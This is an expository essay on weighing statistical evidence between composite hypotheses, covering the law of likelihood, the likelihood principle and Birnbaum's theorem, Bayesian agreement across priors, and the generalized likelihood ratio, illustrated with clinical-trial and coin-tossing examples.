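# Comparing evidence between hypotheses that specify only a set of possibilities

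## Why the likelihood ratio fails when a hypothesis names a set

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one statistical hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose Anna puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80 per cent and Ben puts it at 20 per cent. If it rains, the ratio is 4 in favour of Anna's forecast.

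Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a single probability for the data under each hypothesis, and many hypotheses of practical interest do not provide one. "This drug works in more than a fifth of patients" includes success rates of 21 per cent and 95 per cent, which give very different probabilities to most trial results. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for weighing evidence about such hypotheses, but the rules can give conflicting results for the same data, and none is generally accepted.

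### The law of likelihood

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. Because the data stay fixed while the hypothesis varies, likelihoods need not add up to 1 as probabilities do. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, follows the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards in defining likelihood only up to an arbitrary constant. The constant cancels in a ratio, provided both likelihoods come from the same data and the same form of model.

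A simple hypothesis, such as "this coin lands heads with probability 0.5", gives each possible observation a single probability. A composite hypothesis specifies only a set that contains the true distribution, and the distributions in that set are called the hypothesis's members. For example, "this coin is biased toward tails" is composite and has one member for every probability of heads below 0.5.

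The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in 1965. Under the law, data favour one simple hypothesis over another if the data were more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The biostatistician Richard Royall built a general account of statistical evidence on the law in a 1997 book, and much of the later debate is over his account.

Royall's standard example is a diagnostic test, which Rohde (2004) works through in detail in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*. The test is positive with probability 0.95 if the patient has the disease and 0.02 if not. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 in favour of disease. Royall separates three questions a physician might ask about this result.

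- What should the physician believe? Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio. If one person in a thousand has the disease, odds of 1 to 999 become odds of about 1 to 21, and the patient is probably healthy in spite of the positive result. By Rohde's calculation this happens whenever the probability of disease before the test was below 0.0206.
- What should the physician do? That depends on the odds after the test and also on the stakes. At 1 to 21, treatment makes sense only if neglecting a sick patient is more than 21 times as bad as treating a healthy one.
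- How should the physician interpret the result as evidence? It favours disease over no disease by a factor of 47.5, whether the disease is rare or common and whatever the treatment costs.

Royall's account addresses only the question about evidence. It is attractive because physicians with different prior opinions and different views of the treatment can still agree on the likelihood ratio of 47.5.

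### How strong is strong?

Royall proposed a likelihood ratio of 8 as the benchmark for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. Rohde explains these figures with two urns, one holding only white balls and the other holding white and red in equal numbers. Someone draws from one of them, without knowing which, and returns each ball before the next draw. Every white ball doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so three in a row give 8 and five give 32.

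Writers disagree about whether a likelihood ratio of 8 means the same thing in a drug trial as it does with urns. Hacking wrote in 1972 that he knew of no compelling argument that equal ratios carry equal weight in unrelated problems. Edwards disclaimed any such comparison, while Royall defended it. Vieland agrees with Hacking and compares the ratio to the volume of mercury in a thermometer with no degrees marked. The volume is related to temperature, but converting one to the other still requires calibration.

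A guarantee about error does hold across problems. Let A be a true simple hypothesis and B a false one. The probability that the data will favour B over A by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. The proof takes a few lines. Write f_A(x) and f_B(x) for the probabilities that A and B give to an outcome x, and let S contain every outcome for which f_B(x) is at least k times f_A(x). For each outcome in S, f_A(x) is then at most f_B(x)/k. Adding up over S gives

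$$P_A(S)=\sum_{x\in S} f_A(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in S} f_B(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}.$$

The last step holds because B is a single probability distribution, so its probabilities over any collection of outcomes add up to at most 1. In the diagnostic test, the bound on misleading evidence of strength 47.5 is 1/47.5, or 0.021, and the actual probability of a positive result in a healthy patient is 0.02. Rohde also proves the stronger result that, when A is true, the probability of the ratio favoring B by a factor of k is at most 1/k even if an investigator recomputes the ratio after every observation and stops as soon as it reaches k.

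### Seventeen patients

Royall's book also contains a small clinical study that shows where the law runs out. Seventeen patients received a new treatment, and nine of them had a successful outcome. The investigators believed that the standard treatment succeeded in about 20 per cent of cases, so they wanted to compare two hypotheses about the new treatment's success rate:

- H0: the success rate is at most 0.2.
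- H1: the success rate is above 0.2.

Suppose each patient succeeds independently with the same probability θ. The probability of exactly nine successes is then 24,310 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)⁸, where 24,310 is the number of ways to choose the nine patients and cancels in every ratio. This probability is 0.185 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0021 at θ = 0.2. The law of likelihood applies to these two rates without difficulty, and the data favour 0.5 over 0.2 by a factor of 89.

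But 0.5 is only one member of H1, and 0.2 is only one member of H0. Other pairs give other answers.

| Success rate from H1 | Success rate from H0 | Likelihood ratio, H1 over H0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 17,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 89 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.045 |

In the last row the evidence instead favours 0.2 over 0.9 by a factor of 22. Any success rate above about 0.84 is less well supported than 0.2, because eight failures among seventeen patients would be very surprising if the treatment nearly always worked. The likelihood falls to zero as the rate approaches either 0 or 1, so choosing a suitable pair of rates can produce any positive ratio. Nothing in "above 0.2" or "at most 0.2" determines which pair to compare, so the law does not determine which of H1 and H0 the evidence favours.

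A smaller case from Rohde shows what is missing. A trial with five patients yields no successes. The data favour a success rate of 1/2 over 3/4 by a factor of 32, and they favour 1/4 over 1/2 by a factor of 7.6. But the composite hypothesis "either 1/4 or 3/4" can't be compared with 1/2 yet, because it doesn't give five failures a definite probability until someone specifies how likely each of its two rates is. If 1/4 has more than about a 13 per cent share, the data favour the composite hypothesis, and with a smaller share they favour 1/2. As Vieland points out, those shares lie outside the likelihood, so an account that admits only likelihoods cannot use them.

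The 1/k bound also fails for sets, at least when a person may pick the member after seeing the data. In Rohde's example, someone draws one card from a deck and gets the four of clubs. That result is 52 times as likely if all 52 cards are the four of clubs as it is if the deck is ordinary. If someone named that trick deck in advance, an ordinary deck would produce such a misleading ratio with probability 1/52, which satisfies the bound. But the composite hypothesis that the deck consists of 52 copies of some card includes a trick deck to match any draw, so an ordinary deck is certain to produce a misleading ratio of 52 in favor of one member. Rohde also calculates that if someone spreads their belief in a trick deck evenly over the 52 possible ones, the draw does not change the probability that the deck is ordinary. The same card therefore counts as very strong evidence or as no evidence,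 depending on how one treats the set.

### Is the gap a defect?

Royall thought the law should not be extended to sets. He recommended comparing selected pairs of values and looking at the whole likelihood function. He also gave a reason to doubt that the evidence for one set over another has a single weight. Unless every member of one set has a higher likelihood than every member of the other, the same data can raise one person's odds on H1 and lower another's. In the trial, someone who thinks the success rate must be near 0.5 if the treatment is better than the standard one, and 0.2 otherwise, should become far more confident in H1. Someone who expects any better treatment to have a success rate of 0.9 should become less confident.

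There is a good case for looking at the whole likelihood function. Rohde imagines 20,500 successes in 100,000 trials. A success rate of 0.205 then has more than 2,000 times the likelihood of 0.2, while 0.2 has more than 10²⁵ times the likelihood of 0.22. The statement "the data support a rate above 0.2" would be true of the best-supported value, 0.205, but a reader given only that statement could badly misjudge how far above 0.2 the rate is.

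Critics reply that the graph does not answer the investigators' question. In *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, Zhang (2009) objects that the choice of pairs is subjective, and that many pairwise comparisons may still not settle whether the data support H1 or by how much. Confirmatory drug trials are run to answer that sort of question, such as whether a new treatment is better than a placebo, or no worse than the standard one by more than an agreed margin. Zhang also rejects Royall's point about shifting odds, arguing that it shows only that Bayesian priors are subjective. A 2014 post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, *How likelihoodists exaggerate evidence from statistical tests*, makes a blunter complaint. Conventional testing theory has optimal procedures for one-sided questions like those in drug trials. Royall's account cannot handle such questions, and the post faults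 him for not concluding that his account is inadequate.

The critics seem right that people need answers about sets, but that need doesn't show that the likelihoods alone can provide them. Every proposal for getting such answers adds something that needs its own justification, such as a rule for picking members or a set of weights.

### Where sets come from

A hypothesis can name a set because the question is vague, as in the trial, or because the question is precise but the circumstances are partly unknown. Four sources of such sets matter here.

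In the trial, the hypothesis names a set because it gives only a range for the unknown parameter of interest, the success rate. A commuter's suspicion that her bus is late on more than one day in ten has the same form.

A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not the subject of the question. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a suitcase weighs exactly 20 kilograms and weighs it several times on a cheap scale, without knowing how widely the scale's readings scatter. "The suitcase weighs 20 kilograms" is not a simple hypothesis, because it gives the readings a different probability for each possible degree of scatter. Zhang discusses a trial in which 164 children with a kidney tumour received either chemotherapy or radiation therapy. The doctors were interested in the difference between the two response rates, but any given difference is compatible with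 many pairs of rates, and the probability of the data depends on the pair.

Mixing weights are the proportions of a data source that come from each condition. Suppose that 5 per cent of a café's weekday customers complain and 20 per cent of its weekend customers do. The owner finds a box of undated comment cards. If service has not changed, the probability that a given card contains a complaint could be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, depending on what share of the cards come from weekends. Weekdays and weekends each have a definite probability, and there is a set of possible probabilities only because the owner does not know the mixing weights.

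An observer may not know how the evidence was selected or reported. Suppose a neighbour mentions five football bets, all of them winners, and that he was guessing, with an even chance of winning each bet. The probability that all five reported bets were winners is 1/32 if he reported every bet, but 1 if he mentioned only his wins. The hypothesis that he was guessing therefore allows any probability from 1/32 to 1, depending on how he chose which bets to mention. More reports of the same kind may not help, because a guesser who mentions all of his wins and three in seven of his losses produces the same stream of reports, 70 per cent of them wins, as a skilled tipster who wins 70 per cent of his bets and mentions them all.

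### Rules that could take the ratio's place

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, note that the likelihood ratio is not immediately well defined for composite hypotheses and that its proposed generalizations are in tension with each other. It is natural to require that a general rule reduce to the ordinary likelihood ratio when both hypotheses are simple, and *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) states this requirement explicitly for its own measure. Many rules meet it, even one that compares the worst-fitting member of each set, though Zhang dismisses that rule and it yields zero divided by zero in the trial. Five other rules are serious candidates.

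- An investigator can declare support only when every member of one set gives the data a higher probability than every member of the other, which in the trial means no verdict, because 0.9 loses to 0.2.
- The generalized likelihood ratio divides the highest likelihood found in one set by the highest found in the other.
- The Bayes factor divides one average likelihood by another, after someone has chosen a prior distribution over the members of each set.
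- An e-value is the payoff of a bet against H0 that has an expected return of at most the stake under every member of H0, so that a large payoff counts against the whole set.
- An investigator can also decline to produce a single number and carry the whole collection of probability distributions forward, as a credal set, updating each member as the data arrive.

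## What the likelihood principle settles for sets, and what it leaves open

Under the likelihood principle, two experimental results, even from different experiments, carry the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihood functions are proportional, which means that one function is the same constant multiple of the other at every possible value of the quantity. Because the principle concerns the whole likelihood function, it applies to composite hypotheses as well as simple ones, but it supplies only part of what the law of likelihood lacks. Two people who accept the principle must agree about which results are equivalent, yet they can still disagree about whether nine successes among seventeen patients favour H1 or H0.

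### Three claims about likelihoods

Writers use the name "likelihood principle" for several different claims. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, separate three.

- The likelihood principle: two results are evidentially equivalent if their likelihood functions are proportional.
- The weak law of likelihood: the part of Royall's law that concerns which of two simple hypotheses the data favour, without any measure of strength.
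- The strong law of likelihood: Royall's full law, in which the likelihood ratio also measures strength, so people can compare the strength of results from different experiments.

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf use two experiments to show how the three claims differ. Both experiments test the same pair of simple hypotheses, θ₁ and θ₂. The table gives two possible outcomes of each experiment.

| | Experiment 1, outcome A | Experiment 1, outcome B | Experiment 2, outcome A′ | Experiment 2, outcome B′ |
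|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under θ₁ | 0.423 | 0.564 | 0.846 | 0.12 |
| Probability under θ₂ | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio, θ₁ over θ₂ | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 12 |

Under the likelihood principle, A, B and A′ are equivalent, because both probabilities for A are three-quarters of those for B and half of those for A′. The principle does not imply that A favours θ₁, and it implies nothing about how A compares with B′. The weak law implies that all four outcomes favour θ₁, but not which does so most strongly. Only the strong law ranks B′ above the other three.

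Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, distinguishes comparing different data with respect to the same hypotheses, as the likelihood principle does, from comparing different hypotheses with respect to the same data. The principle is of limited help with the trial because the investigators want to make the second kind of comparison. Steel argues that Bayesians have a compelling reason to accept the likelihood principle, but no comparable reason to accept that data support two hypotheses equally whenever the data are equally probable under both. Suppose an observation raises the probability of one hypothesis from 50 to 75 per cent and of another from 10 to 15 per cent. The support is equal if measured by the ratio of new probability to old, but five times as great for the first hypothesis if measured by the difference. Steel thinks different measures may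 suit different purposes.

The strong law also requires numerical probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove versions of the likelihood principle and the weak law for cases in which scientists can only rank probabilities, but they find no such version of the strong law. Their example, from the revised version of *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, is Galileo's discovery in 1610 of four objects moving with Jupiter. Astronomers could agree that his observations were more probable if the objects orbited Jupiter than if they did not, without any basis for assigning numbers to those probabilities.

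### Twelve tosses or three heads

A coin-tossing example shows why the likelihood principle is controversial. Someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets three heads, the last on the twelfth toss. She may have planned to toss twelve times or to stop at the third head. The probability of heads is θ.

- If she planned twelve tosses, the probability of exactly three heads is 220 × θ³ × (1 − θ)⁹, because the three heads can fall in 220 different sets of positions.
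- If she planned to stop at the third head, the probability of needing twelve tosses is 55 × θ³ × (1 − θ)⁹. The last toss has to be a head, and the other two heads can fall in 55 different pairs of positions among the first eleven tosses.

The first function is four times the second at every θ, so the results are equivalent under the likelihood principle, but not in a standard significance test. Such a test reports a p-value, which is the probability, if the coin is fair, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If she suspects a bias toward tails, the results at least this extreme under the first plan are zero, one, two or three heads in twelve tosses, and the p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073. Under the second plan, they are all the results that take twelve or more tosses, and the p-value is 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the evidence against a fair coin is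 significant only under the second plan.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents this pair of plans as a classic illustration and attributes the disagreement to the p-value's dependence on outcomes that were not observed. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf give a medical version. The standard cancer treatment has a 94 per cent survival rate, and two of the hundred patients on a new treatment die, the second being the hundredth patient. The same patient outcomes give a p-value of 0.057 if the doctors planned to treat a hundred patients, and about 0.016 if they planned to stop at the second death (the paper has 0.014).

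### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two principles that many of its opponents accepted. Those opponents were mostly frequentists, who judge a statistical method by how often it would lead to errors in repeated use.

Under the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment are equivalent as evidence if they have the same sufficient summary. A summary of the data is sufficient if, given the summary, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the value of the unknown quantity. For twelve planned tosses of a coin, the number of heads is sufficient because, given that number, every order of heads and tails is equally probable whatever the coin's bias.

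The conditionality principle concerns randomly chosen experiments. Suppose a laboratory flips a coin to choose between a precise scale and a crude one, and gets the precise one. Under the principle, the reading provides the same evidence as it would if the crude scale had never been an option.

Birnbaum's proof combines the two, and the coin tosses are enough to show how.

1. Imagine a mixed experiment in which a separate fair coin decides between the plan of twelve tosses and the plan of three heads.
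2. By conditionality, getting three heads after the separate coin picks the twelve-toss plan is equivalent to getting three heads under that plan alone. In the same way, needing twelve tosses after it picks the three-heads plan is equivalent to needing twelve tosses under that plan alone.
3. In the mixed experiment these two outcomes have probabilities of 110 and 27.5 times θ³(1 − θ)⁹. Given that one of them happened, the chance that it came from the twelve-toss plan is 110/137.5, or 0.8, whatever the value of θ. A summary that merges the two outcomes is therefore sufficient, and by the sufficiency principle they are equivalent.
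4. Three heads in twelve planned tosses is therefore equivalent to needing twelve tosses for three planned heads.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. A frequentist who accepts both premises therefore seems bound to give up p-values.

One objection to the proof is that its premises conflict, because the conditionality principle in step 2 treats information about which plan was in force as essential and the sufficiency principle in step 3 discards it. Deborah Mayo has argued on related grounds that the proof fails, and she counts how a result would vary over repeated sampling as part of the evidence. Her critics think she changed the premises. According to *Strong Likelihood Principle* (2026), Mayo reads conditionality as an instruction to analyse the experiment actually performed, while the statistician Philip Dawid replies that Birnbaum's principle states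 an equivalence that holds in both directions. In *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017), Peña and James Berger find that Mayo's sufficiency principle also differs from the usual one. A contributor to *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) thinks her main objection rests on a misunderstanding of the proof.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, makes a more precise objection to step 4, which links several equivalences in a chain. Some relations cannot be chained this way. For example, 6 shares a factor greater than 1 with 2 and with 3, but 2 and 3 share no such factor. Evans shows that conditionality has the same problem. In his example, an experiment produces two numbers, each either 1 or 2, and θ is also either 1 or 2. The first number alone has the same distribution for both values of θ, and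 so does the second, but the pair does not. A statistician who observes (1, 1) may therefore condition on either number. Both choices give a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of θ = 1, but the error rates differ. If θ is 1, the best-supported value is correct half the time after conditioning on the first number, and only a third of the time after conditioning on the second. Conditionality makes each analysis equivalent to the full experiment, but it does not directly make them equivalent to each other, and few frequentists would accept that they are.

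Evans concludes that the theorem needs the extra premise that people should accept every equivalence chaining produces. With that premise, conditionality alone yields the likelihood principle, so sufficiency is redundant. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, use Lean, a program that checks proofs, to confirm these conclusions for finite experiments, and find that four applications of conditionality are enough to link any two results with proportional likelihoods. They also show that anyone who assigns each result a single "evidential meaning", and reads equivalence as equality of meanings, has already accepted the extra premise, because equality always chains. Greg Gandenberger has published a replacement proof that, according to Evans, avoids some of the earlier objections.

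*Strong Likelihood Principle* objects to the conclusion rather than the premises. On this view, a likelihood function assigns values to probability distributions, and parameter values are only labels for them. θ = 0.25 labels one distribution when the plan is to toss the coin twelve times and another when the plan is to toss until three heads appear, so the two likelihood functions are not about the same things and the principle cannot compare them. This objection seems hasty, because the coin's tendency to land heads is the same physical quantity under either plan, and it is what the person tossing the coin wants to know.

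Birnbaum's proof is less of a challenge to frequentists than it first appeared, because they can reject the chaining. The dispute matters much less for Bayesians. If two results have proportional likelihood functions, then by Bayes' theorem a given prior leads to the same final probabilities for both, including the probabilities of composite hypotheses.

### Equivalent results, conflicting verdicts

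H0 is the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and H1 is the hypothesis that it has some other probability of heads. H1 is composite, and two of the candidate rules from the previous section can compare it with H0.

The generalized likelihood ratio uses the member of H1 that best fits the data. For three heads in twelve tosses, that is θ = 0.25, and the ratio is 4.8 in favour of H1. The Bayes factor requires a prior. If every value of θ under H1 is equally plausible in advance, it is 1.4 in favour of H1. The constants 220 and 55 cancel in both calculations, so neither result depends on the stopping plan, and both rules obey the likelihood principle.

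The generalized likelihood ratio and the Bayes factor can still disagree about which hypothesis the data favour. If the coin had landed heads four times in twelve tosses, the generalized likelihood ratio would favour H1 by a factor of 2.0, while the Bayes factor with the same prior would favour H0 by a factor of 1.6. The likelihood principle gives no reason to prefer either answer. It requires only that anyone using one of these rules give the same answer for equivalent results.

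This works only if the prior stays fixed. Some Bayesians use reference priors, which they derive from the design of the experiment, and Peña counts these, along with p-values, as violations of the principle. A generalized likelihood ratio obeys the likelihood principle, but a p-value based on it, which Lincovil Curivil and Patriota consider, does not. That p-value measures how often the ratio would come out at least as unfavourable to H0 as it did, so it depends on the probabilities of results that did not occur. Whether e-values comply is less settled, and Chugg and colleagues rate the sequential version of e-values as only approximately compliant with a strict form of the principle.

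### When the sampling process matters

People sometimes take the likelihood principle to mean that it never matters how the data came about. The principle has no such consequence. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, following the statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, split the probability of a record x with n observations into two factors:

$$P(x)=h(x;\theta)\times s(n\mid x;\theta,\varphi).$$

Here h is the probability that the measurements come out as they did, and s is the probability that the investigator stops after n of them. The quantity φ represents everything else that affects stopping, such as the budget.

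If s depends only on the data, the investigator can ignore it. Under a plan to stop at the third head, s is 1 for a sequence that ends with its third head and 0 for a sequence that ends with its second. Any sequence that could arise under two such plans has the same likelihood under both. If s depends on φ but not on θ, it still cancels when comparing two values of θ with φ fixed. But s can depend on θ. Suppose the sponsor of a drug trial ends it early after privately seeing good results from another hospital. Early stopping is then more probable if the drug works, so the decision to stop is evidence that it works.

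A selective reporting rule affects the likelihood in a similar way. Suppose that the seventeen patients in the trial example are only those whose results a clinic chose to publish. The clinic publishes every success, but it publishes each failure only with probability r. Given the number of published results, each one is a success with probability

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+r(1-\theta)}.$$

If r is 1, the clinic publishes everything, and nine successes among seventeen results favour a success rate of 0.5 over 0.2 by a factor of 89, as before. If r is known to be 1/4, a published result has a 50 per cent chance of being a success when the true success rate is 0.2, and an 80 per cent chance when it is 0.5. The same nine successes and eight failures then favour 0.2 over 0.5 by a factor of 22.

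If nobody knows r, even "the success rate is 0.2" is a set of hypotheses, with one member for each value of r. The member with r equal to 1/4 gives the published results exactly the same probability as a success rate of 0.5 with full publication, so more results of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, as with the football tipster. An investigator has to learn about r, for example by finding out how many patients the clinic treated.

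The likelihood principle still holds here, but the unknown is now the pair θ and r. Someone who cites the principle as a reason to ignore selective publication is using the wrong likelihood function. We still need to check whether the model is right, even if we accept the principle. A separate contribution to the 2014 discussion criticizes people for using Birnbaum's theorem to argue against such checks.

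### What every prior agrees on

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf also ask what all Bayesians would agree on, whatever their priors. They prove three results, which hold for composite hypotheses as well as simple ones.

Claim 3 gives the likelihood principle a Bayesian meaning. Two results have proportional likelihood functions if and only if they lead to the same final probabilities under every prior.

Claim 2 concerns direction. All priors agree that data favour H1 over H0, or at least do not count against it, if and only if every member of H1 gives the data at least as high a probability as every member of H0 does. (The data must also have some positive probability under every member.) To see why, write the change in the odds as a ratio of weighted averages:

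$$\frac{\text{odds on } H_1 \text{ after the data}}{\text{odds on } H_1 \text{ before the data}}=\frac{\sum_{\theta\in H_1} w_1(\theta)\,P_\theta(x)}{\sum_{\theta\in H_0} w_0(\theta)\,P_\theta(x)}.$$

The weights w₁ and w₀ are a person's relative degrees of belief in the members of each set, and the weights for each set add up to 1. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values in it, so if the lowest likelihood in H1 is at least as high as the highest in H0, the ratio of H1's average likelihood to H0's cannot fall below 1. But if some member of H1 has a lower likelihood than some member of H0, a person who gives all her weight to those two members will get a ratio below 1, so not everyone will agree that the ratio is at least 1.

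The trial example fails this test because a success rate of 0.9 has a lower likelihood than 0.2. If the two people in Royall's argument about shifting odds both start at even odds, the one who expects a rate of 0.5 under H1 ends up 99 per cent confident in H1, and the one who expects 0.9 ends up only 4 per cent confident. More patients would not help, because rates close enough to 1 have a lower likelihood than 0.2 if treatment fails for at least one patient, and rates close enough to 0 have a lower likelihood than rates above 0.2 if it succeeds for at least one. All priors can therefore agree about these two hypotheses only when every patient has the same outcome.

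A prior that isn't confined to two values can also cause the problem. In *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, and the question is whether it has a bias toward heads. One of the priors that Mayo-Wilson and Saraf consider is smooth but strongly concentrated near θ = 1. Two tails would surprise someone with that prior, so the tosses roughly double their probability that the coin has no bias toward heads. That probability is still only about 1 in 10¹⁶, but it rises, whereas most people's would fall.

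People with different priors may all agree that the data favour one hypothesis without agreeing on any minimum strength. Suppose doctors could rule out success rates above 0.84 before the trial. Every remaining member of H1 would then have a higher likelihood than every member of H0, and the trial would pass the test. But the two sets meet at 0.2, and someone who was almost certain that the rate was very close to 0.2, on one side or the other, would see almost no change in the odds. No factor above 1 would therefore be small enough for everyone to agree that the data favour H1 by at least that much.

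Claim 1 is about comparing two results, and it gives more agreement. Under every prior, one result supports H1 over H0 at least as strongly as another if, for every member of H1 paired with every member of H0, the likelihood ratio is at least as high for the first result as for the second (again with a condition about zero probabilities). For example, among seventeen patients, moving from nine successes to twelve multiplies the likelihood ratio of any higher success rate to any lower one by the cube of the ratio of their odds, which is always more than 1. Everyone therefore agrees that twelve successes would be better evidence for H1 than nine, even though some people would lower their odds on H1 after either result.

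### Should the comparison stop there?

Claim 2 shows that Royall had a principled reason for refusing to extend the law of likelihood to sets. He wanted an account of evidence that people with different priors could share, but in the trial such people can disagree about which set the data favor. Zhang determines which set they favor only by adding axioms, which lead to comparing the best-fitting member of each set.

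Refusing to make these comparisons leaves many of the investigators' questions unanswered. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog, complains that an account limited to simple hypotheses covers only "rather artificial cases". Another post there, *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), quotes Royall's view that observations "have no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis H". The post objects that learning one hypothesis is less likely than another provides no evidence for or against either.

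Nuisance parameters make it harder to reach a verdict when every prior must agree. In the example of the suitcase and the cheap scale, some prior will pair the best-fitting weight with an absurd degree of scatter in the readings, and that one prior is enough to prevent a verdict. An unknown budget can also prevent a verdict between success rates of 0.5 and 0.2, if it can change the probability of stopping at seventeen patients by a factor of more than 89.

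In their revised paper, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf allow the requirement of agreement to be limited to permissible priors. For the coin that landed heads eight times in ten, they describe a family of moderate priors, and under each of them the data raise the probability of a bias toward heads. Background knowledge or institutional rules can determine which priors are permissible, as when a court requires jurors to begin with a strong presumption of innocence. But someone must then defend the choice of priors, which is the sort of dispute Royall hoped to avoid.

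In the trial, I think reporting only what all priors agree on gives extreme opinions too much influence. A person as unfavourable to H1 as the earlier examples allow believes that the success rate is exactly 0.2 if H0 is true, and either 0.5 or 0.9 if H1 is true. The data lower her odds on H1 only if she puts less than about 1.1 per cent of her weight under H1 on the rate of 0.5. If she puts 2 per cent on it, the data raise her odds by a factor of 1.8. A report that "not all priors agree" would be correct, but it would not show how unusual a prior must be to disagree.

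## Comparing the best-fitting members

In the trial, the generalized likelihood ratio compares the best-fitting member of H1, a success rate of 9/17 (about 0.53), with the best-fitting member of H0, a rate of 0.2. The result is

$$\left(\frac{9/17}{0.2}\right)^{9}\left(\frac{8/17}{0.8}\right)^{8}\approx 91$$

in favour of H1, well above Royall's benchmark of 32 for strong evidence.

Statisticians have long used this ratio inside significance tests. Using it as a measure of evidence in its own right is a newer idea, called the generalized law of likelihood. Zhang (2023), in *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology*, credits the idea to independent proposals by the statistician David Bickel and by Zhang and a co-author. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, starts from inference to the best explanation, the philosophical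 principle of preferring the hypothesis that would best explain what has been observed. He therefore judges a set of possibilities by the one that best explains the data.

### Two axioms and a theorem

In the 2009 paper, Zhang derives the law from two axioms. Let A and B be any two sets of distributions.

- Axiom 1: if the lowest likelihood in A is higher than the highest likelihood in B, the data support A over B.
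- Axiom 2: if the data support A* over B, and A* implies A, the data also support A over B.

("Lowest" and "highest" stand for the infimum and supremum, which also cover sets whose likelihoods approach a limit without reaching it.)

Theorem 1 states that the data support A over B whenever the highest likelihood in A exceeds the highest in B.

1. Some member a of A must have a higher likelihood than every member of B, and higher than their supremum. Otherwise no likelihood in A would exceed the highest in B, which contradicts the assumption.
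2. Let A* be the simple hypothesis that a is the true distribution. Its only likelihood is higher than the highest in B, so by Axiom 1 the data support A* over B.
3. If a is the true distribution, the true distribution is in A, so A* implies A. By Axiom 2, the data support A over B.

The axioms determine which hypothesis the evidence supports, but not how strongly. Zhang calls the ratio of the two highest likelihoods a natural measure of strength, but acknowledges that it does not follow from the axioms. A rule that reduced the ratio for large sets, without moving it past 1, would also satisfy both axioms.

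Axiom 1 is hard to dispute, since all priors agree in the cases it covers, but Axiom 2 is easier to dispute. Suppose that 1 in 50 cats in a town is hairless, and 1 in 1,000 dogs, and that all the hairless dogs belong to one breed that never has hair. Someone hears that a neighbour's new pet is hairless. This supports "it is a dog of that breed" over "it is a cat" by a factor of 50. Belonging to the breed implies being a dog, so under Axiom 2 the news also supports "it is a dog" over "it is a cat", even though hairlessness is 20 times as common among cats as among dogs.

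Zhang could reply that the known frequencies of the breeds make "it is a dog" a simple hypothesis, whereas nobody knows how to weight a success rate of 0.5 against one of 0.9. The distinction is fair, but it means "support" in Axiom 2 cannot simply mean a rise in the odds. Zhang's reason for the axiom is that a theory should never favour "θ is θ₁" over "θ is θ₁ or θ₂". Chalom and Prado (2015), in *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm*, accept a weak form of the first axiom for their method, but not the second.

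### Using the ratio

The rule can also answer the question of how far the new treatment's success rate exceeds 0.2. Moving the boundary between the two hypotheses gives these ratios for the same nine successes in seventeen patients:

| Hypotheses compared | Generalized likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Above 0.2 against at most 0.2 | 91 |
| Above 0.3 against at most 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Above 0.4 against at most 0.4 | 1.8 |
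| Above 0.5 against at most 0.5 | 1.03 |

The data strongly favour some improvement on the standard treatment, but they provide little evidence on whether the new treatment works in more than half of patients. Zhang proves that the smallest set the data favour over its complement by a factor of k consists of the values whose likelihood is within a factor of k of the maximum. In the trial, the set for k = 8 runs from about 0.29 to 0.76.

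The same method also handles nuisance parameters. In the trial of children with a kidney tumour, 83 of 88 (94.3 per cent) responded to chemotherapy and 69 of 76 (90.8 per cent) to radiation therapy. The investigators wanted to show that chemotherapy was non-inferior, meaning that its response rate was no more than 10 percentage points below radiation's.

A profile likelihood removes a nuisance parameter by maximizing over it. If γ is the quantity of interest and ω is the nuisance parameter, the profile likelihood of γ is

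$$\tilde L(\gamma)=\sup_{\omega} L(\gamma,\omega).$$

For a difference of zero, the best-fitting pair has a response rate of 92.7 per cent in both groups. If chemotherapy is exactly 10 points worse, the best-fitting pair is about 84.9 per cent for chemotherapy and 94.9 per cent for radiation. Comparing the observed rates with each of these pairs gives the ratios Zhang reports: 1.4 in favour of chemotherapy being better and 138 in favour of non-inferiority. The trial provides strong evidence that chemotherapy is not much worse than radiation, but very little that it is better.

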